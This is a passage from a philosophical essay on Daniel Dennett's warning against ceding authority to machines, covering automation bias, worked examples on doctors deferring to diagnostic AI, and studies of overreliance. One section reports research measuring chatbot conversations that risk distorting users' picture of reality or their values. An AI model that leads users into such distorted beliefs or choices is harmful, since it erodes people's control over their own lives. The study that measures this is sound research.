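In the 2019 debate, Stuart Russell addressed the weak point in this scheme by asking whether Dennett had overlooked programs that are neither conscious nor mere tools. He described programs with explicitly represented goals and gave a small example, AlphaGo, which DeepMind had built to play the board game Go. AlphaGo could be extremely competent in what he called its "little world" without being conscious. Russell also asked whether consciousness would necessarily arise as such programs became more competent, and if so, how to avoid creating it.

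Dennett conceded that such systems could be very intelligent without being conscious. He said that a machine could use all the methods that Judea Pearl and others had developed for analysing cause and effect and still have no acquaintance with its own internal states. It could even test hypotheses before acting on them, like one of his Popperian creatures, and do so unconsciously. He doubted whether this should count as thinking.

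For the debate, Chalmers had suggested a minimal definition of autonomy, under which a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Dennett preferred to treat autonomy as free will, which he did not want to give machines. But Chalmers's definition fits Russell's programs well, and such a program's effect on the world depends on its goals and powers, whether or not it has free will.

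The concession weakens the 2015 essay, whose last two sentences contrast machines more intelligent than people taking control with clueless machines receiving too much authority. Russell's program fits neither description. It has no human ambitions or loyalties, so Dennett could still call it mindless, but it may have extensive knowledge of the world and of how to achieve the goal its designers gave it. Any harm it does may come from pursuing a badly chosen goal very competently. Earlier in the debate, Dennett had said that nobody had yet made the pattern-finding systems of 2019 into anything like an agent with its own goals. That was a reasonable description of most of them at the time. Companies have since used language models to build agents that plan, use software and work through many steps towards a user's goal.

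### Five machines

The table applies the definitions to Dennett's three examples, Russell's one example, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The entries are judgments, and the comprehension entries depend on how far each system can detect that something has gone wrong. None of the five would pass the contract test.

| System | Competence | Comprehension | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
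| Calculator | Arithmetic | None | None |
| GPS receiver | Locating a vehicle and planning routes | Almost none: it replans after a missed turn | Slight: it works towards a destination that the driver sets |
| Watson (2011) | Questions in the style of *Jeopardy!* | Slight: it estimated its confidence in each answer | Slight: it played to win a quiz |
| AlphaGo | Go | Narrow: it compared possible moves before playing | Clear, but only within Go |
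| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics, programming and much else | Partial and uneven | Clear when a user gives it a goal and software to use |

In 2011, Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* on television, but it answered "Toronto" in a category on U.S. cities. It had rated its confidence in that answer as low, so it had some information about its own reliability, but it did not firmly grasp that a Canadian city could not be right. Dennett's 2019 essay compares Watson to a cerebellum or an amygdala, parts of the brain that support a mind but are not themselves minds.

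AlphaGo is harder to classify. Clatterbuck asks how a Popperian creature can choose among imagined actions if it doesn't comprehend its own model and hasn't yet tried the actions in the world. AlphaGo shows one way, since DeepMind trained part of the program to estimate the chance of winning from any position. But in the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it misjudged an unexpected move and kept rating its own position highly for several turns, with no independent way to check its estimate.

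By 2026, an AI model was clearly competent in at least one demanding field, mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems that month and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

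Whether Astra understands the mathematics is a further question. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* recalls Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. A machine can likewise pass a test by picking up patterns that have little to do with the subject being tested. Such patterns are unlikely to explain success on nearly every problem in a varied set of research-level mathematics, but a high score doesn't rule them out for any particular problem. Nor does it show how the machine would handle a badly posed one. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests that probe successes and failures in different dimensions of understanding, which fits Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees.

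Unfamiliar tasks are more revealing because the usual method doesn't apply. In the 2019 debate, Dennett approvingly quoted a definition of intelligence that the psychologist Guy Claxton had adapted from Jean Piaget: "knowing what to do when you don't know what to do". ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that by putting a system into game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for Astra with its standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

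A system that merely repeated familiar patterns would probably not do this well, and "clueless" is a poor description of one that does. But the two scores differed even though the model was the same, so a good part of its ability to cope with novelty depended on the software around it. Anyone who trusted Astra in a new setting because of the higher score would need to know which software setup they were using.

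Results from open-ended research are less encouraging, though they come from only two cases and an earlier model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is what one would expect from agents that could carry out the work but only partly understood what it was for.

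### Whether the argument needs "clueless"

If current models comprehend some of what they do, Dennett's second premise is false as he worded it. His conclusion may still hold, because the harm he describes comes from giving a machine more authority than its competence justifies, which can happen however much it understands. Putting a heart surgeon in charge of a central bank would be the same mistake, even though the surgeon understands surgery.

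A machine's lack of comprehension makes people more likely to overestimate its competence and less likely to notice the error. When a person succeeds at a difficult task, others can usually infer that the person can do easier tasks of the same kind, because understanding carries over. That inference is less safe with a machine. A person's hesitation over a strange case also warns others, whereas a machine may not hesitate. Both points need only the weaker premise that the machine is less competent than people suppose and gives no reliable sign of where its competence ends.

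The weaker premise is better for Dennett's purposes because people can test it without first settling his dispute with Searle. They can give a diagnostic system cases unlike those in its training, then count how often it is wrong and how often it signals doubt. The premise also agrees with Dennett's remark that whether Watson thinks is beside the point.

The drawback is that the warning then applies to some tasks and not others. If a machine is as good as people believe and reliably flags the cases it can't handle, people who give it authority are not overestimating its competence, and Dennett himself said that doctors would be morally obliged to use a better diagnostician. In 2019 he still saw a problem with such machines, and he called it "black box science". Scientists were making and trusting oracles whose workings they did not know, perhaps with proofs that the answers were very good.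 Such a proof would show that an oracle was accurate, but not how it reached its answers.

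## How authority passes to machines by reasonable steps

On Dennett's account, authority can end up in the wrong place without anyone making a foolish decision. According to Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Dennett said that people would turn over responsibility for major decisions "for the very best of reasons". That makes the danger harder to prevent than one caused by recklessness, because the people taking each step can defend it.

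### From option to obligation

The 2015 staircase lists tasks that people have handed over, but it does not explain why they can't easily take them back. Dennett explained this in his 2019 essay, while discussing Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. "Options become obligatory", he wrote, because people accept a small drawback in return for a new power and soon depend on the new tool so heavily that they can no longer thrive without it.

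Dennett compares this to how primates lost the ability to make vitamin C. Most mammals make their own, but primates came to live largely on fruit. While fruit was plentiful, a mutation that disabled the ability did an animal no harm, so natural selection didn't remove it. The loss harmed distant descendants, among them sailors who got scurvy on long voyages. Dennett also lists clothes, cooked food, vaccinations, credit cards and the Internet as things that people now can't do without, and expects AI to become another "tomorrow if not already today".

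With AI, the change might begin when one clinic buys a system that reads scans faster and more accurately than its staff. Patients and insurers begin to prefer that clinic, so nearby clinics buy the system too. Medical schools then spend less time teaching students to read scans unaided, and hospitals stop hiring people for that skill. Clinics are still free to refuse the system, but refusing now costs far more than it did when the first clinic had the choice, because they must pay for training that the profession used to provide.

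The analogy with vitamin C is limited because evolution cannot look ahead, whereas a hospital can notice that it is becoming dependent and pay to keep an alternative. Dependence is also not bad in itself, and few people would give up vaccines or cooked food to recover their ancestors' self-sufficiency. But the vitamin C case does show that a step can be harmless when taken and harmful much later, so the absence of early harm is poor evidence that delegating is safe.

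Dennett's example of digital recording shows the same delay over a much shorter period. Listeners gave up analogue formats for cheap, nearly perfect copies, and only audiophiles minded the small loss of quality. But the same technology made it possible to forge recordings almost undetectably, which threatens the use of photographs and tapes as evidence. This is a more serious loss, and people comparing compact discs with vinyl records had no reason to consider it.

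In the debate, Chalmers described a further step, from machines that advise to machines that act. Dennett wanted AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it would last. Tesla's cars at first only displayed a route, but the company then added a button that let the car follow it on motorways. Chalmers expected armies to move in the same way from software that helps soldiers identify targets to weapons that fire on their own, because the faster side would win. Dennett granted that this was "a real and important issue". He said he feared that people would give machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

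### Medicine and the obligation to know

The medical example goes back almost thirty years before the Edge essay, to Dennett (1986), *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance*, published in the journal *Daedalus*. He later reprinted it in his collection *Brainchildren*. According to a review of that book on Danny Reviews, the article examines what the information glut and advances in AI mean for medical practitioners, and for ethics more generally.

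Dennett explained how a new option can turn into a duty, in passages quoted in Vanderheiden's *The Obligation to Know* (2015). He argued that earlier generations could live virtuous lives partly because they could not find out much about distant problems. Information technology has "multiplied our opportunities to know", and traditional ethical doctrines turn those opportunities into obligations. A careful driver who once had to check that nobody was standing behind the car must now also wonder about acid rain and the global economy.

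Dennett thought nobody could fully carry this burden. He noted that moral philosophers like to ask what a passer-by owes one drowning man, but people now hear "a thousand cries for help" every day, with ample information about how to answer each one. Traditional ethics offers little guidance on which to ignore. A diagnostic machine seems to ease this problem because it can take in far more information than a doctor has time to read, but it is also one more thing a conscientious doctor ought to consult.

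Vanderheiden draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to explain where the obligation stops. Ignorance is culpable when the information is available and a person makes too little effort to get it. The effort required grows with what is at stake. A doctor who misses a rare disease today, with a reliable system on the desk and a life at risk, has a much weaker excuse than a doctor who missed it in 1950 and might have had no practical way of recognising it.

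This supports a duty to consult the machine, but not a duty to obey it. In the 2015 essay, Dennett goes straight from a duty to use Watson's results to a malpractice suit for any doctor who defies them. A doctor could meet the duty to use the results by reading the machine's diagnosis carefully, then find a reason to doubt it in a particular patient, decide otherwise, and still face the lawsuit.

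English law does not go as far as Dennett's prediction, at least as interpreted in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a March 2026 article. Under *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. The article argues that statistical superiority alone cannot create a duty to adopt an AI system, because it is uncertain what information such a system has in a given case. It proposes that endorsement by medical institutions, together with minimum standards of transparency, should determine when doctors may use a system and when they must. It also considers liability both for disregarding a prediction and for relying on one.

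Even so, the *Bolam* test could help make the option obligatory, because it compares a doctor with other doctors. While half the profession works without AI, a doctor who refuses it can easily find respectable colleagues who do the same. As those colleagues retire or adopt AI, that defence weakens, even if the AI has not improved.

Once a tool is routine, people also stop discussing it. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025) considers Quebec's Law 5, which requires physicians to tell patients when automated decision-making has assisted in their care. According to the article, physicians bound only by their ordinary duty to inform would eventually mention the risks of such systems as briefly as they now mention those of blood tests. Law 5 arguably adds a duty to explain that does not shrink as the technology becomes familiar. The article leaves open whether this duty is worth the delay it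 may cause in adopting useful tools. But the law is at least an attempt to keep people aware that using such a tool is a choice, even after it becomes standard.

Watson itself never met Dennett's condition. After its *Jeopardy!* victory, IBM promoted it heavily as a tool for medicine, especially cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than $60 million on a Watson project and shelved it before it entered routine use. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Dennett had become more sceptical by the time of the 2019 debate. When Chalmers remarked that Watson had become more of a brand name, Dennett still called it "a great tool" but said that some of what surrounded it was "hype, to put it politely".

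Watson's failure counts against any claim that authority inevitably passes to machines. Hospitals could see that the system was not delivering what IBM had promised, and doctors went on making the decisions. The reasonable-steps premise applies only when a machine performs better, or people believe it does.

### If the machine is better, what is wrong with deferring?

Dennett's closing warning is in tension with his main example, a diagnostic system "provably more reliable" than any doctor. Deferring to such a system seems to give it only the authority its competence justifies.

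In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls such systems artificial epistemic authorities. They serve laypeople as human experts do, and in some domains they outperform the experts, with fewer false positives and false negatives. Lange writes that deference is particularly compelling when a layperson has no beliefs or reasons of their own, or has conflicting ones. Most patients are in that position, but doctors usually aren't, because they have examined the patient and have some independent evidence.

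The tension arises because "reliable" describes an average over many cases, whereas a doctor has to decide one case at a time. In an invented example, cases are either ordinary or unusual. In ordinary cases, the system gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. In unusual cases, the system is right 40% of the time and the doctor 60%. Let u be the share of unusual cases.

System's accuracy = 0.9(1 − u) + 0.4u = 0.9 − 0.5u

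Doctor's accuracy = 0.8(1 − u) + 0.6u = 0.8 − 0.2u

The system is more accurate overall when 0.9 − 0.5u is greater than 0.8 − 0.2u, that is, when u is less than one third. If 10% of cases are unusual, the system is right 85% of the time and the doctor 78%. A hospital that had to choose one of them to make every diagnosis should choose the system.

The hospital has a third choice, which is to let the doctor see the system's answer and sometimes overrule it. Let a be the share of ordinary cases in which the doctor does so, and b the share of unusual ones. Overruling the system in an ordinary case lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points, and overruling it in an unusual case raises the chance by 20. With 10% of cases unusual, the combined accuracy is

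0.85 − (0.9 × 0.1)a + (0.1 × 0.2)b = 0.85 − 0.09a + 0.02b

This is better than always deferring only if 0.02b is greater than 0.09a, which means the doctor has to overrule the system more than 4.5 times as often in unusual cases as in ordinary ones. The table shows the results that different habits would produce.

| Doctor's habit | Ordinary cases overruled | Unusual cases overruled | Overall accuracy |
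|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0% | 0% | 85.0% |
| Never defers | 100% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Overrules at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Somewhat selective | 10% | 40% | 84.9% |
| More selective | 10% | 60% | 85.3% |
| Perfectly selective | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |

The "somewhat selective" doctor does slightly worse than the machine alone, despite being four times as likely to step in when the case is unusual. Ordinary cases are nine times as common, so even a low rate of needless overruling produces many mistakes. A doctor who overrules the machine in more than about 22% of ordinary cases does worse than the machine alone, even if they catch every unusual case. The doctor improves on the machine only if more than a third of the overruled cases are unusual, which is the earlier threshold applied to overruled cases instead of all cases.

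The example assumes that all errors are equally serious, although missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also assumes that the four accuracy rates are known and fixed, which leaves out any decline in the doctor's skill, and that seeing the machine's diagnosis does not sway the doctor's independent diagnosis, although it might do so even when the machine is wrong. Finally, it assumes that, within each type of case, the doctor's decision to overrule is unrelated to who is right. This last assumption may be unfair to doctors, because one who has just seen a decisive biopsy result has good reason to overrule the system even in an ordinary case.

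With those assumptions, both of Dennett's claims can be true. The system deserves more trust than the doctor on average, but giving it the final word in every case still takes it beyond its competence in one case out of ten. Always deferring to it is a mistake if the doctor can tell which cases are unusual, because it wastes knowledge the hospital already has. Otherwise, it is the best policy available, even though it harms some patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly.

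In a malpractice suit, a court that judged every override by the system's overall record would compare 85% with 78% and conclude that the doctor should have deferred. Doctors would learn to stop overruling the machine even in unusual cases, and the possible two-point gain would disappear. For some patients, the legally safest choice for the doctor would then differ from the best treatment. A rule requiring doctors to give their reasons would do less damage, provided that courts were willing to accept a good reason that led to a bad outcome.

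Lack of time also limits selective overriding. *The Moral First Aid Manual* (Dennett, 1986), a lecture that expanded the *Daedalus* article, gives the example of a perfect forecasting method that is useless to a weather bureau because it needs thirty-six hours to produce a twenty-four-hour forecast. A doctor who needs an hour to check each of a machine's diagnoses can't check them all, and will defer to the machine in most cases, whatever the hospital's policy on overruling it.

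### What a test of overall accuracy can establish

To decide whether to defer to the system, a hospital can compare how doctors alone, the system alone, and doctors using the system perform on the same kind of cases. Such a trial is much better evidence than a vendor's promise, but the worked example shows that its main result could mislead the hospital in two ways.

"Provably more reliable" always means more reliable on a particular mix of cases. Suppose a system gets 90% of ordinary cases right and a doctor gets 80%. If researchers filled half their test with unusual cases, perhaps because those make more interesting vignettes, the doctor might win by 70% to 65%, even though neither's ability had changed. A hospital therefore needs to know how closely the test cases resemble those of its own patients.

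The other concerns the doctors who use the system. Suppose they score 81.5%, which is better than doctors alone and worse than the system alone. An administrator might conclude that the doctors add nothing and should stop overruling the system. But in the table, doctors who overrule the system at random get that score, and the same people might reach 87% if they learned to recognise unusual cases. The average alone doesn't show whether doctors have nothing to contribute or intervene at the wrong moments. To show which, the researchers would have to report how often doctors overruled the system in each type of case, and who was right.

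Even a perfectly selective doctor's effect on overall accuracy would be hard to detect. A trial would need about 4,700 independent cases in each group to tell 87% accuracy from 85% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). A small trial could easily find no significant difference and lead a hospital to believe that human oversight was worthless.

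Test results can also go out of date. If a new disease appeared, or the hospital began to serve a different population, the share of unusual cases might rise from 10% to 40%. The system's accuracy would then fall to 70% and the doctor's to 72%. Deferring to the system would have become the worse policy, though no one had made a new decision and the trial that justified deferring was still on file. This is perhaps the clearest way a reasonable delegation can turn into authority beyond competence.

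### Nobody decides on the total

A series of sensible decisions often leads to a good result, so Dennett needs a reason to expect a bad one here. He suggests dependence and lost skill. Shared error is another reason, which his essay does not discuss.

In the same imaginary example, 10% of cases are unusual, and before the system arrives, a patient's first opinion is wrong 22% of the time. If the patient sees a second doctor whose errors are independent of the first one's within each type of case, both will be wrong only 5.2% of the time. When only the first doctor is wrong, the patient gets a correct second diagnosis and can tell from the disagreement that something needs checking.

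Now suppose that every hospital adopts the same system and always defers to it. The first opinion improves, because it is wrong only 15% of the time. But the second hospital's system gives the same answer as the first, so both opinions are wrong in the same 15% of cases, and there is no disagreement to signal a possible error. Although each hospital improved its own diagnoses, together they removed a safeguard that no single hospital provided, and the patients who relied on second opinions are worse off.

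Doctors read the same textbooks, so their errors are not fully independent, and the actual loss would be smaller. Hospitals could also reduce the loss by using different systems, if those systems had different weaknesses. But no single hospital has much reason to choose a less accurate system just to add variety across hospitals. Someone responsible for all of them would have to ask for it, and the step-by-step process does not give anyone that role.

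A later wording of the essay's last line fits this better than the original. Philosophy Break quotes Dennett as saying that the danger lies in "prematurely ceding authority" to thinking tools whose comprehension people overestimate. The word "prematurely" makes timing part of the complaint. Even if a machine's accuracy stays the same, delegating to it may be unsafe until hospitals have studied unusual cases, kept some independent opinions and planned for changes in their patients.

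### Trial by AI

Medicine is a favourable case for delegation because doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. Near the end of the 2019 debate, an audience member said that human decisions are often pathological and asked whether AI might solve some problems better. Dennett replied that he could foresee it but was not sure he liked what he saw. He asked the audience whether, if charged with a heinous crime, they would choose trial by AI over trial by a jury or a judge, and under what conditions.

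Dennett deliberately picked an example "on the knife's edge". Chalmers said he would not want a judge who was hungry just before lunch. Dennett agreed that some judges are "all too human", but he did not answer his own question.

*The Moral First Aid Manual* suggests why the question is harder than the medical one. In it Dennett discussed John Stuart Mill's claim that people can rely on ready-made moral rules as sailors rely on the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Sailors are right to use the almanac instead of doing the calculations themselves, but Dennett thought the comparison with ethics failed for three reasons. Moral philosophers, unlike astronomers, do not agree on a theory. Ethics also lacks a workable procedure for calculating answers, which astronomy has. And nobody has derived everyday moral rules from an underlying theory, as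 the tables are derived from astronomy.

Dennett added that the consequences of an act have no natural end point at which to judge it. A chess program can work backwards from checkmate, but there is "no checkmate in life". Years after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote, nobody could yet say whether the accident would count as good or bad.

A criminal verdict is partly a factual judgment, like navigation, and partly an ethical one. Whether the defendant committed the act is a matter of fact, but courts seldom get independent proof afterwards, so it would be hard to show that an AI judge was more accurate than a human one. Agreement with past verdicts would not show this, because those verdicts include the errors the AI is supposed to avoid. Someone also has to make ethical decisions, such as how many guilty people a court should acquit to avoid convicting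 one innocent person, and a machine does not justify a ratio by applying it.

Letting defendants choose between a jury and an AI also creates a problem. Innocent defendants want the most accurate court available, while guilty ones hope for a mistake. If people came to believe that the AI was more accurate, innocent defendants would tend to choose it, and prosecutors and the public would start to suspect anyone who asked for a jury. More defendants would then choose the AI to avoid suspicion, which would make the remaining requests for a jury look even worse. Defendants would still have a legal right to a jury, but an innocent person could hardly use it without looking guilty.

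## Trusting a system beyond its competence

The first of Dennett's two conditions for leaving mental drudgery to machines was that people not delude themselves about the machines. He thought people trust machines too much because they overestimate how much machines understand. If the cause is haste or habit instead, correcting that overestimate will not protect them.

### Three separate errors

The delusion Dennett describes can involve three errors. People can credit a system with understanding it lacks, misjudge where it is reliable, or fail to check an output when they could. The errors often occur together, but each can occur alone.

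Suppose a tourist believes that a translation app understands French as well as a Parisian does. She uses it only to read menus, which it translates accurately, and she asks the waiter whether a dish contains nuts, since a mistake about that could hurt her. She is wrong about the app's understanding, but she relies on it only where it works.

A sailor may know that his tide-prediction software understands nothing and only calculates tides from the motions of the moon and sun, but not realise that it ignores the weather. One night a strong offshore wind pushes the water a metre below the predicted height, and he runs aground. He could not have checked the depth because his sounder had broken. His only error was to misjudge when the software was reliable.

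A lawyer may know that her language model is a statistical program that doesn't understand the law and sometimes invents court cases. But it is late on a Friday, and she files her brief without looking up the cases, even though she has a legal database open on the same screen.

Telling the lawyer that the model doesn't understand law would change nothing, because she already believes that. The sailor needs to know what his software leaves out. Only the tourist holds the false belief that worried Dennett, and she comes to no harm. Dennett's explanation works only if that belief leads people into errors like the lawyer's and the sailor's often enough to matter.

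Failing to check is an error only when the likely harm from a wrong output outweighs the cost of looking.

### ELIZA, CYRUS and Cog

Dennett cited Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA as his evidence that people give machines too much credit. Dennett dated the program to the early 1970s, but Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s and published a description in 1966.

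The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, applied that word's rule, swapped pronouns such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a stock reply. If a user typed that her mother hated her, the program might ask who else in her family hated her. If it found no keyword, it asked her to go on. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a patient who mentions a boat trip and is asked about boats won't conclude that the therapist has never heard of them.

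Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. In his 2019 essay, Dennett wrote that Weizenbaum was dismayed at how easily such a shallow program persuaded people they were having a serious conversation. The psychiatrists who proposed developing such programs into automatic therapists are a better example of what Dennett feared than the secretary, who only confided in ELIZA, because they were considering giving one responsibility for patients.

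In the 1980s, Dennett had already examined how people come to overestimate machines. Dennett (1985) argued in *Can Machines Think?* that people misimagine the Turing test "by orders of magnitude". He thought the full test, in which a judge may ask anything, was so demanding that a computer was unlikely ever to pass it. The trouble came from weaker tests. In *Turing Tests*, a message to an early AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) reported Dennett's conclusion that the unrestricted test was "plenty strong if well used" but that weakened versions were "everywhere in the air".

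Dennett explained the difference with a mock test for being a great city. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sporting contest, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that can offer all this probably has much else too. But if the mayor of a small town learned of the test, the town could arrange just those attractions and pass without being a great city, so the test is informative only if nobody sets out to pass it.

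A person who talks sensibly about a subject usually knows much more about it than they have said, so a few questions are often enough to judge them. Dennett tried this on CYRUS, a program by the computer scientist Janet Kolodner that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State. It could say whether Vance's wife had met the wife of the Israeli prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, the program couldn't answer yes or no. Someone who had asked only the first kind of question would have had no reason to expect this failure. CYRUS is closer to Dennett's 2015 warning than ELIZA is, because it shows how crediting a program with understanding could make someone misjudge its reliability.

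The robot Cog's movements misled people. Dennett worked on Cog with the roboticist Rodney Brooks at MIT, and in Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate he describes taking one of his teaching assistants to see it. At the time, the engineers had Cog's arm clamped to a bench, unattached to its shoulder. The assistant shook its hand and screamed, "It's alive!" The arm had elastic actuators, so it moved smoothly, without the jerks she may have expected from a robot. Dennett added that some MIT students had started discussing their moral obligations to the robot, although it was never "within a country mile" of being conscious.

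The handshake with Cog shows how little it takes to make a machine seem alive, but not that people will trust such a machine's judgment. In the same debate, Dennett offered a partial explanation for that trust when he complained that AI products have a "paper-thin" human interface that is "deeply deceptive about what they understand". On this view, people take a friendly voice or a fluent answer as evidence of an unrelated ability.

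### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines long before people could talk to them. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka popularised the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with only gauges and others with gauges and an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, about two thirds followed it. In a 2012 review of medical decision-support systems, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision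 by 26%.

The students' aid had no personality and could not hold a conversation. A simpler explanation for their overreliance is that the aid was usually right and watching the gauges took effort, although some students may have thought it understood flying. Overreliance therefore doesn't seem to require the illusion of understanding that ELIZA created, though the illusion might make it worse.

### Doctors given bad advice

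Researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors when a language model gives them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their single-blind randomised trial, which ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors were in three of the six cases.

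Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The group that received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The true effect was probably substantial, because a trial this small would usually miss a slight one, but small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

The comparison does not isolate automation bias, because both groups received AI suggestions. Suppose that doctors working alone would score 70% on a case, and that a correct suggestion raises their score to 80%. Doctors who completely ignored a wrong suggestion would still score 70%, ten points below the other group, without any automation bias. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

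AI-Rx concluded that formal training "doesn't prevent automation bias". That is too strong if it means that training doesn't help, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course and there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The results suggest only that 20 hours of instruction was not enough to protect doctors fully.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania describe experiments that do have an unaided baseline. Psychologists often divide reasoning into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

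They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, who each completed about seven problems. The problems came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, which anyone can check by adding up the prices. Many people say ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

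Participants could consult an AI assistant, and Shaw and Nave controlled whether its answers were right. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points above the baseline when the assistant was right and 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 15-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the 80% acceptance rate. The questions are designed to tempt people into wrong answers, so some who accepted a wrong answer would have given one anyway. The fall is measured against accuracy without help, so it excludes those mistakes. It is also clearer evidence of a failure to check than the physicians' trial, because participants needed only school arithmetic to catch the error.

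The results do not show that participants were foolish to use the assistant. If it is right in a share p of cases, and the two effects stay the same, the average change in accuracy is

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15 percentage points

This is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people who consult it this uncritically would still gain 21 points on average. They would lose accuracy only on the questions it gets wrong, and could do even better by checking those. As with the diagnostic system in the hospital, deferring can be a good habit overall and still cause avoidable mistakes.

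### Disempowerment in real conversations

People also ask chatbots questions that, unlike laboratory puzzles, may have no right answer, such as whether to leave a partner or how to answer an angry relative. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for signs that such conversations weaken people's control over their own lives. A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it risks leading the user to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. The researchers counted disempowerment as "actualized" when the conversation contained signs that this had happened.

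Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of disempowerment potential, about 8%. Software development made up about 40% of use but showed little of this potential. Overall, fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Actualized disempowerment followed a similar pattern across subjects, at lower rates.

One possible reason for the difference is that code gives quick feedback. A crash shows the user that the advice was wrong, whereas someone who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote may never learn whether another would have been better. But the low rate for software doesn't mean that programmers rely on Claude appropriately. A programmer who accepts insecure code without reading it is trusting Claude too much, but the study could easily miss this because it may not distort the programmer's values or sense of reality.

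The researchers also rated "amplifying factors", including how dependent the user seemed and whether the user treated Claude as an authority. *Who's in Charge?* does not count these factors as disempowerment in themselves, but higher levels of them tended to go with higher rates of both potential and actualized disempowerment. This is a correlation. A person in a crisis might lean on Claude and also make decisions they later regret, without either causing the other.

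The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats these problems as risks to human autonomy. It concludes that AI use may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. Dennett made the same two complaints in 2015, in less tentative terms.

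### People also reject good advice

Dennett wrote that "the human tendency is always to over-endow" machines with understanding. Even if he is right, this doesn't always make people trust machines too much, because they often reject a machine's good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Participants tended to think a person would be better at learning from mistakes.

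In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little seems to depend partly on their expertise and on whether they have just watched it fail.

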